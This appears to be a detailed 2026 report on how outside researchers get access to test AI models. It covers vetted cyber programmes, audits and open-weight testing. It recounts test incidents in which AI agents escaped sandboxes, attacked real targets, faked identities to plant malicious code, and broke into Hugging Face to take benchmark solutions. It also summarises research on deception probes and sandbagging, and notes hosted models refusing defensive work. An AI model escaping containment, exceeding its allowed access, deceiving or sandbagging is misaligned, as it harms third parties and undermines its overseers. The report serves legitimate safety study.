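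OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what approval changed in May, using the example of a user who requests working attack code for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, to check that a repair has worked. An ordinary user gets a refusal or a warning, while an approved user gets the code. The model still refuses when the approved user asks it to try the attack on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, carries out the attack on a test server.

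In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI reviews organisations separately, and it doesn't offer the programme in every region. Approved users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

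Individuals who turn off the required security settings can lose approval and must then pass the identity check again. Others have lost it because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI also monitors approved users. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model OpenAI released to some Red customers in November checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something risky.

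Blue approval makes almost no difference for the riskiest requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of test requests for advanced security work, while the version for Blue users responded to 2% and the ordinary version to 1.5%. These requests involved the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue users probably notice a bigger difference in everyday defensive tasks. Individuals also wait longer for permissive access to new models. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but individuals using the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still had the standard safeguards. Some security workers have turned to downloaded models instead.

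### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. They must show government photo ID and may have to take a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access allows authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 approved users each. These users need background checks and outside evidence of competence, such as professional certifications or credit for finding a published flaw. Specialized Access covers tests on critical systems such as power grids. Each organisation can have at most 25 users in this tier, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

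Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Neither company's guide gives the number of people it has approved or turned away, so outsiders can't work out how hard it is to get in.

### Doing security work and testing the model

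A security worker with Daybreak Red access may use the model to attack her employer's payroll server if her employer agrees. If she tries to talk the model into attacking a hospital to see whether it will, she is testing OpenAI's safeguards, which her approval doesn't cover. She must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, which ban "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic's approved users must likewise follow its full usage policy, which forbids jailbreaking without authorisation.

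Some tests fall in between. Suppose she sets up a few deliberately vulnerable machines in her own lab and measures how often the model can break into them. She owns the machines, and each request looks like normal security work, but she is doing it to measure the AI. Neither company's guide addresses this case.

Approval would let her measure the model's ability much more accurately. If the model could solve 600 of 1,000 advanced tasks but responded to only 2% of them, she would record about 12 successes, compared with about 570 at a 95% response rate. The lower figure mostly reflects the safeguards, while 570 is close to the model's real ability. She would still need an ordinary account to test how well the public is protected, because that is what an unapproved attacker would have.

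OpenAI's general scheme for researchers comes closer to permitting tests of the model. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year on public models, and wants to support work on topics including misuse, red teaming and worst-case behaviour. But researchers must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI tells anyone who thinks their research led to a ban to appeal through its help centre. OpenAI could therefore fund a red-teaming project and then suspend the researcher's account for it. A test that OpenAI has funded presumably isn't "unsolicited", but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

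The scheme is also slow. OpenAI reviews proposals every three months and pays out four to six weeks after a review, so someone who applies in early January might wait until May.

Two other OpenAI schemes have different aims. Its safety fellowship provides a stipend and API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a plan to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT to help them do science with it.

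Assessors chosen by OpenAI have its clearest permission to attack a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants them to check whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks. They would have "grey box" access, which usually means testers know something about how a system works inside but can't see all of it.

| Scheme | Who can join | Attacks on the model's safeguards | Publication |
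|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers | Approval doesn't authorise them | No rule in OpenAI's guide |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Need separate authorisation | No rule in Anthropic's guide |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | People at research institutions and nonprofits | A listed topic, but the usage policies apply | OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
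| OpenAI's outside assessors | Organisations that OpenAI selects | Allowed within an agreed scope | OpenAI gets time to fix flaws and can request redactions |

### Who is left out?

People without an institution can join the lowest cybersecurity tiers, but they can't get OpenAI's research credits. University labs that study AI can apply to Anthropic as organisations, but the evidence it requests for Red Team Access suits testing firms and the in-house red teams of companies and governments. A lab whose main evidence is published papers about AI models may not qualify.

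For applicants abroad, the published rules depend more on location than on nationality. OpenAI's research credits, for example, are available only in countries where it sells API access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible for a tool that can break into networks, but they could exclude an honest lab because of what its government might do.

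No published rule excludes critics, but the broad criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI, for example, considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Its support staff can't explain the checks behind a rejection, so a rejected critic couldn't tell whether her views had counted against her, and OpenAI would find it hard to prove that they hadn't.

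Researchers who study harms outside cybersecurity get the least from these programmes. Anthropic states that approval changes only its cyber safeguards, so the usual biology filters still apply to a biologist. A team that counts racial stereotypes or dangerous medical advice needs assurance that a few thousand odd-looking requests won't get its account suspended, not fewer refusals on malware. Neither cybersecurity programme provides that assurance.

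### When outside tests went wrong

In August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real targets during third-party cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the strongest argument for controlling who can test a model with its safeguards lowered and how they do it.

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

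In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data leaving its systems, but the behaviour had started up to three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those rates don't reliably show how the models behave elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also admits that it never told the agents how they could use the internet, and that in some runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately.

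Irregular, a testing company, told the models that they had no internet access when they did. OpenAI reported that one of its models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* adds that Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, including one in which a malicious package ran on 15 real systems, and that Meta was also affected. OpenAI called the cause a misconfiguration. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This suggests that the developers may share some of the blame.

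A lone researcher with the same access might never have noticed the traffic that alerted AISI's security team. A badly isolated test can harm other people even if the researcher means well, so developers have good reason to require secure equipment and live monitoring before they switch off safeguards.

But AISI and Irregular were the kind of testers that vetting would approve, since the developers knew who they were and had agreed to work with them. The incidents are therefore better evidence for rules about how people run dangerous tests than for rules about who may run them. They also don't justify much control over someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a phishing email, because the chatbot's classifiers are still on.

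OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop. In September OpenAI published principles for assessors and said it would give them access to models earlier in development. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. On 28 September AISI reported that, this time in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

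### Audits by consent

A hired auditor can learn things that no one could learn through an approved account. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to see a model's internals, its training process and the company's records, and to interview staff. An outsider with an account might discover that a safeguard fails, but an auditor could also find out whether the company knew about the failure before release and what it decided to do.

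Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest. The group considers level 1 the best anyone achieves today and recommends it as a minimum for the most advanced developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Several of them work for organisations that do this kind of assessment and would gain from more of it, but they are frank about how little current audits can establish.

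OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, show both the value and the limits of a developer's consent. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it to be harmful. Few outsiders could run such an experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had rejected and why. But the assessors had to trust OpenAI's data because they hadn't run the experiments themselves.

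An audit needs the company's agreement, so the company can influence how it is done. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. For its 2026 risk report, METR let each company approve which of its non-public information could appear. The auditing paper suggests standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also proposes that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report when the public version is redacted.

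OpenAI's embedded assessments, which now involve four outside organisations, fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly.

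OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise of employee-level access "just an awkward overpromise". He may hold a grudge, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators and knew how such access worked.

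### Gradual trust and dependence

Developers argue that they should start with a few users and admit more as their checks improve. In May OpenAI said it expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying people, defining what work they may do and spotting misuse. Starting small lets a company discover its mistakes while few people can exploit them.

The record partly supports this argument. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in April the company gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations. By October, an individual with a paid account and a passport could apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. But access has widened mostly for security workers, and not comparably for people who test the models, although many of their tests are far less dangerous than writing attack code.

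Critics worry that hired evaluators will go easy on a company whose invitation they need, and the same concern applies to approved account holders. The company can also see approved testers' work before they publish it.

A dispute over Daybreak data shows why that matters. In late October OpenAI told people using Blue on personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. After complaints, a safety lead at OpenAI told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. That probably reassures most users, but if a tester's prompts reveal a new jailbreak, OpenAI could block it before she has finished measuring how often it works. Blocking it would make the public safer, but her figures might no longer describe the model that people are using. Another team would need OpenAI's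 approval to check those figures on the same permissive version.

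## What can researchers test when they hold the model's weights?

A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat a colleague's test on exactly the same version without asking anyone. She can also run tests that an ordinary account doesn't allow, such as reading the model's internal activity or training it further to find out whether it has an ability that doesn't appear in ordinary tests. Her main obstacle is hardware, because the best open-weight models have become too large for the computers that most university labs own.

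### Who can still cut off a copy

No developer can suspend a downloaded copy, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. Developers have more control before the download. Meta, for example, has required people to give their names and accept its licence before downloading Llama models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, set no such condition for GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* lists it as ungated.

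Researchers who can't run a large model on their own machines have to rent a server, which again requires an account. A researcher installs the weights on the server herself and can study everything inside the model. If the cloud company closed her account, she would lose the server and any results saved only there, but she could copy the weights to another company's server and continue.

A researcher who uses a hosting company's API has less control than one who runs the weights herself. The host runs the model and can filter her prompts, log them or ban her, but she can usually switch to another host. CloudPrice lists GLM-5.3 at Fireworks AI, FriendliAI, Novita, Together AI and Z.ai itself. Most of them charge $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). None of these companies can end a study of GLM-5.3 the way OpenAI can end a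 study of its closed models. However, hosts may compress the weights or add filters, so she can't assume that two hosts offer the same model. If she uses Z.ai's own API, she is again a customer of the model's developer and has to accept its *Terms of Use*.

### Repeating a test exactly

If a hosted chatbot refuses to write a phishing email in March and complies in June, a researcher can't tell whether the developer changed the model, changed a filter, or changed nothing and the response differed by chance. If she has the weights, she can at least rule out a change to the model. Hugging Face gives each version of a model's files an identifying code, which she can publish with her results. This is a useful precaution because the files can change after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 25 August, and somebody changed the files on its page on 4 September.

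The same weights can still give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the model to always pick the most likely next token, which should produce the same answer every time, but they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

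The cause was the software that ran the model. It processes several requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the most likely token. When He's team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 answers matched.

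An account holder couldn't have done this experiment, because she can't see or control what else the server is processing. The variation hardly matters for most safety tests, since a refusal rate averages over many answers. It matters more when a tester wants to show that a particular alarming answer came from the model.

### Probabilities and internal activity

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some hosted APIs return a few of these probabilities for the model's own answers. A researcher with the weights can get all of them for any text, including text the model has never produced in her tests.

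Researchers who hold a model's weights can measure rare behaviour. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a certain answer, a researcher would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a hosted model, that many attempts might well get her account flagged. With the weights, she can calculate the probability of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

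Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which addresses the same question as Reid Southen's work on Midjourney. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 word for word. For Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least 50% for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% of the book for an early Llama model of similar size. The 50% threshold is demanding, since the model must give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 98.6% on average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most other books, so the Harry Potter result is not typical.

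An account holder could have caught some of this copying by asking the model for the passages. But if a passage didn't appear, she couldn't have told whether a filter had removed it or the model had never memorized it.

With the weights, researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between prompt and answer. When a model makes a false statement, they can use its activations to test whether the statement is an honest mistake or whether something inside the model distinguishes it from a true one. The text alone may look the same in both cases.

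For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it gave honest and dishonest answers in simple exercises. The researchers used these recordings to train a probe, a small statistical classifier that scores activations for signs of deception. They then tested it on more realistic scenarios, including one in which the model hid insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

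Apollo still considered the method too weak to rely on as a defence against deception. One reason for caution is that the researchers had mostly told or pressured the model to deceive, so they knew the right answer. A model that deceived in an unfamiliar way might produce different activations.

### Comparing versions and training them further

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some release both versions, which lets outsiders find out what the later training changed. Customers of a closed model normally get only the finished version.

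*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on a standard set of harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to about 69% of them and the chat model to none. When the researchers started the base model's answers for it with an apology and the first few words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell to about 2%, although nobody had trained it to refuse. The two versions' token probabilities also differed most at the start of the answer. Much of the safety training had apparently taught the model how to begin a refusal, which is weaker protection than the chat model's perfect score suggests.

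Comparing two finished models can be just as informative if they share a base model. According to LM Studio's *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and its gains come from more training afterwards. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of reasoning about software flaws and how to exploit them, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. These are the developer's own figures, but outsiders can download both models and check them. If the figures are right, most of GLM-5.3's score came from the later training, and an evaluator who tested only the base model would have missed its effect.

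Testers can also train a model on examples of a task to check whether it can do more than it shows. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already, because a few examples are rarely enough to teach a hard skill. Some developers sell this kind of training through their APIs, but they can inspect the examples and reject any that break their rules.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried this in a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, training some to sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test) under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify those models, even using the models' answers, their activations and further training. Methods that relied on answers alone failed on models that imitated a weaker model well, and probes like Apollo's were promising but sometimes wrong.

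Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct example of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The technique is therefore better for finding out how capable a model could be than for detecting deception.

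### How much hardware does it take?

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters. If each parameter is stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory. At 4 bits each, it needs 35 GB. The computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing. CloudPrice's memory estimate for GLM-5.3 is about 20% higher than the weights alone require, and long documents or many simultaneous requests can take more.

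Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese news site IT Home, that the model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on a leaderboard for AI agents. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for any one token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

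The table lists only the memory needed to hold the weights. The rental prices are based on Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 GB of memory and rented for $4.39 an hour from the cloud company RunPod in mid-2026.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | H200s for the 4-bit copy | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 | $4.39 |
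| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,507 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | 4 | $17.56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 16 | $70.24 |

Ten H200s could barely hold the 4-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with only 10 GB left for working memory. Cloud companies commonly rent these chips in machines of eight, so a researcher would probably rent two machines, which would cost about $1,700 for a day of testing. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out such machines, recommends eight H200s to run GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, or roughly four at 4 bits. GLM-5.2 is about the same size as GLM-5.3.

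Using a hosting company's API is often cheaper than renting GPUs. If a researcher sends 10,000 requests of 500 tokens each to GLM-5.3 and gets 1,000-token answers, she pays about $7 for the input and $44 for the output. The same $51 would rent four H200s for just under three hours, and she would spend some of that time loading the model. Renting makes more sense when she needs the model's activations or wants to train it.

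Training takes much more memory. One common method updates every parameter and needs about 16 bytes for each, or around 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers with less money can compress the model and train a small add-on instead. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) showed that this was possible for a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 GB of memory.

A lab with one chip can also choose a smaller, weaker model. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compared models on 64 coding tasks. The model that fitted on a single chip solved about a third of them, while the leading closed model solved 40. The largest open-weight model matched the closed one but needed a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

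### Compression can change the result

Compressing a model to 4 bits rounds every parameter to one of a few values. This rounding can matter a great deal in a safety test, though Yotta Labs' description of it as giving up "a little quality" is probably fair for everyday use.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or dangerous information. Models trained with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing their weights to 4 bits each raised that average to 83%.

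Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the model's parameters only slightly. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44, and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.4 either way. A researcher who tested only one copy could therefore be wrong about the other, since unlearning can mostly work in the full version but fail in the compressed one.

A popular model may be available in many compressed copies. noze's *GLM-5.3* found several kinds on 2 September, eight days after the release, made by different groups with different methods. One set had 74,544 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the original. Two papers that report results for "GLM-5.3" may therefore be based on different files. Researchers can deal with this by naming the exact copy they used and running a sample of their tests on the uncompressed version, even if they can only afford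 to rent enough chips for an afternoon.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort and uses the highest by default. A lab that chooses a lower level to save money might record a score that understates the model's ability.

### What licences still forbid

Some licences for model weights forbid much the same things as a usage policy. The best-known example is the licence for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. It incorporated an acceptable use policy that banned, among other things, generating fraud and malicious code, so a researcher who asked the model for a phishing email could have breached it. Meta could then have ended the licence, which would have required her to "delete and cease use of" the model. To enforce this, Meta would have had to learn of the breach and, if she refused, go to court.

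The clause probably worried lawyers more than testers. A university that wants to comply with its licences may still forbid a study, and a researcher who publishes under her own name makes a breach easy to find. Some of Meta's later terms exclude some people altogether. The Llama 4 licence doesn't grant individuals who live in the European Union any rights to models that handle images as well as text. A researcher living in Paris can still download a copy of Llama 4, but she has no licence to test it.

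Licence terms can change quickly, as they did for Z.ai's models. *The GLM-130B License*, which covered an early model in the same family, was revocable, allowed only non-commercial research, and prohibited military use. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share software for nearly any purpose. The model has no usage policy, and SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits".

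Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, write that the shift to open licences began when DeepSeek replaced its custom licence with MIT for its R1 model. Many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or the similar Apache 2.0 licence in 2025, and Western developers have been adopting open licences in 2026.

The licences for some of the largest Chinese models have since become somewhat more restrictive again. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word, but companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. Under the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026), hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million.

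These conditions are aimed at competitors and don't restrict an academic who runs the model herself. They could affect her indirectly by leaving her fewer hosts to rent from, although Willison found seven companies already offering K3 when its licence was new. She also has to check the licence for each release, because K3's terms may not apply to later models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate licence for the newer model.

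### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company first tried to investigate the breach with hosted models, but they wouldn't help, so it used an open-weight model instead.

The agent came from OpenAI, though neither company knew that at first. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the limits of their abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left its usual classifiers off. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might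 store the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend it collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems. It reached some internal datasets, and OpenAI says it took test solutions from the production database. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, which is reassuring for anyone who tests weights downloaded from the site.

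Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline of the attack, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from actions meant to mislead investigators. To do that, the models had to read the attacker's actual commands and malicious code. Hugging Face sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

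Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. On 27 July it published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which also covers how it used GLM-5.2.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only gradually. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after the disclosure, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

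The attacking models ran with reduced refusals, while the victim's investigators faced the full safeguards. Those safeguards did not malfunction, since they received thousands of attack commands from a customer that nobody had approved for such work and had no way to detect that the customer was the victim.

OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open models when the two companies made contact. The only evidence for the refusals is Hugging Face's own account, and its disclosure gives neither the names of the models nor the number of blocked requests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model and that GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block such work, which makes the refusals easy to believe. The estimate of the time saved also comes from Hugging Face,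 which benefits from the lesson it drew because its business depends on people using open models.

Hugging Face advised security teams to have a capable model installed and checked before an attack, and said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X, calling for "more powerful models without restrictions" for all defenders.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis. But a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for a decision on its application, and even an approved customer would have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

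### Are security researchers switching?

Hugging Face encouraged others to follow its example. On 20 July its employee Boudier published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a guide to running an open model for defence. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.2 was climbing the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that there were growing fears American safeguards would drive customers to Chinese competitors. Writing on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warn at length about misuse of the newer GLM-5.3, but even they accept that it can help defenders.

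It is hard to tell how many security researchers have switched. GLM-5.2 also attracted users because it was cheap and nearly as good at programming as the leading American models, and the usage charts don't separate these users from people whose requests had been refused. OpenRouter's customers can still have their accounts banned, since they reach the model through a hosted service. Hugging Face's record shows 442,064 downloads of GLM-5.3, but not who downloaded it or why.

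Analysts also disagreed about what American companies should do. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the safeguards had created an opening for competitors, but he wanted companies to keep the protections and give different users different levels of access.

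Hugging Face wanted GLM-5.2 to read a log. It was not testing how often the model lies, helps criminals or gives dangerous advice. A security team that uses the model to look for holes in its employer's software isn't testing the model either. These cases show that people turn to open weights when a hosted model blocks defensive work. Llama's popularity with red teamers, which Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024, is still more direct evidence that people use open weights to test the models themselves.

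## Do results from open-weight models apply to closed ones?

If the researcher gets her own copy of GLM-5.3 to write a phishing email, how much that shows about ChatGPT depends on what she wants to claim. Her result is good evidence that the leading closed models are able to write such an email and weaker evidence that they tend to agree to. It is almost no evidence about whether a criminal could get one from ChatGPT, because OpenAI also uses filters and account bans to prevent misuse.

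### What closed models can do

A researcher can infer more about closed models from an open model's successes than from its failures. The best closed models are generally more capable, so if an open model can do a task, the best closed ones very probably can too once their safeguards are off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's page of findings, lists an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It would be surprising if the strongest closed models couldn't do the same. But if GLM-5.3 had failed, they might still have succeeded.

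An open-weight model can still be ahead of closed ones on a skill its developer concentrated on. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting such flaws.

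*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the overall gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, to find when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in early November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counted only released models, so developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

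Most other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI has its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* separates short hacking tasks from long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, matched GLM-5.2 to older American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the centre's earlier test of a rival Chinese model.

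| Measure and date | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best at the time | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
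| Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | AISI |
| Hacking benchmarks, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The spread is due partly to the models and dates and partly to the choice of tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

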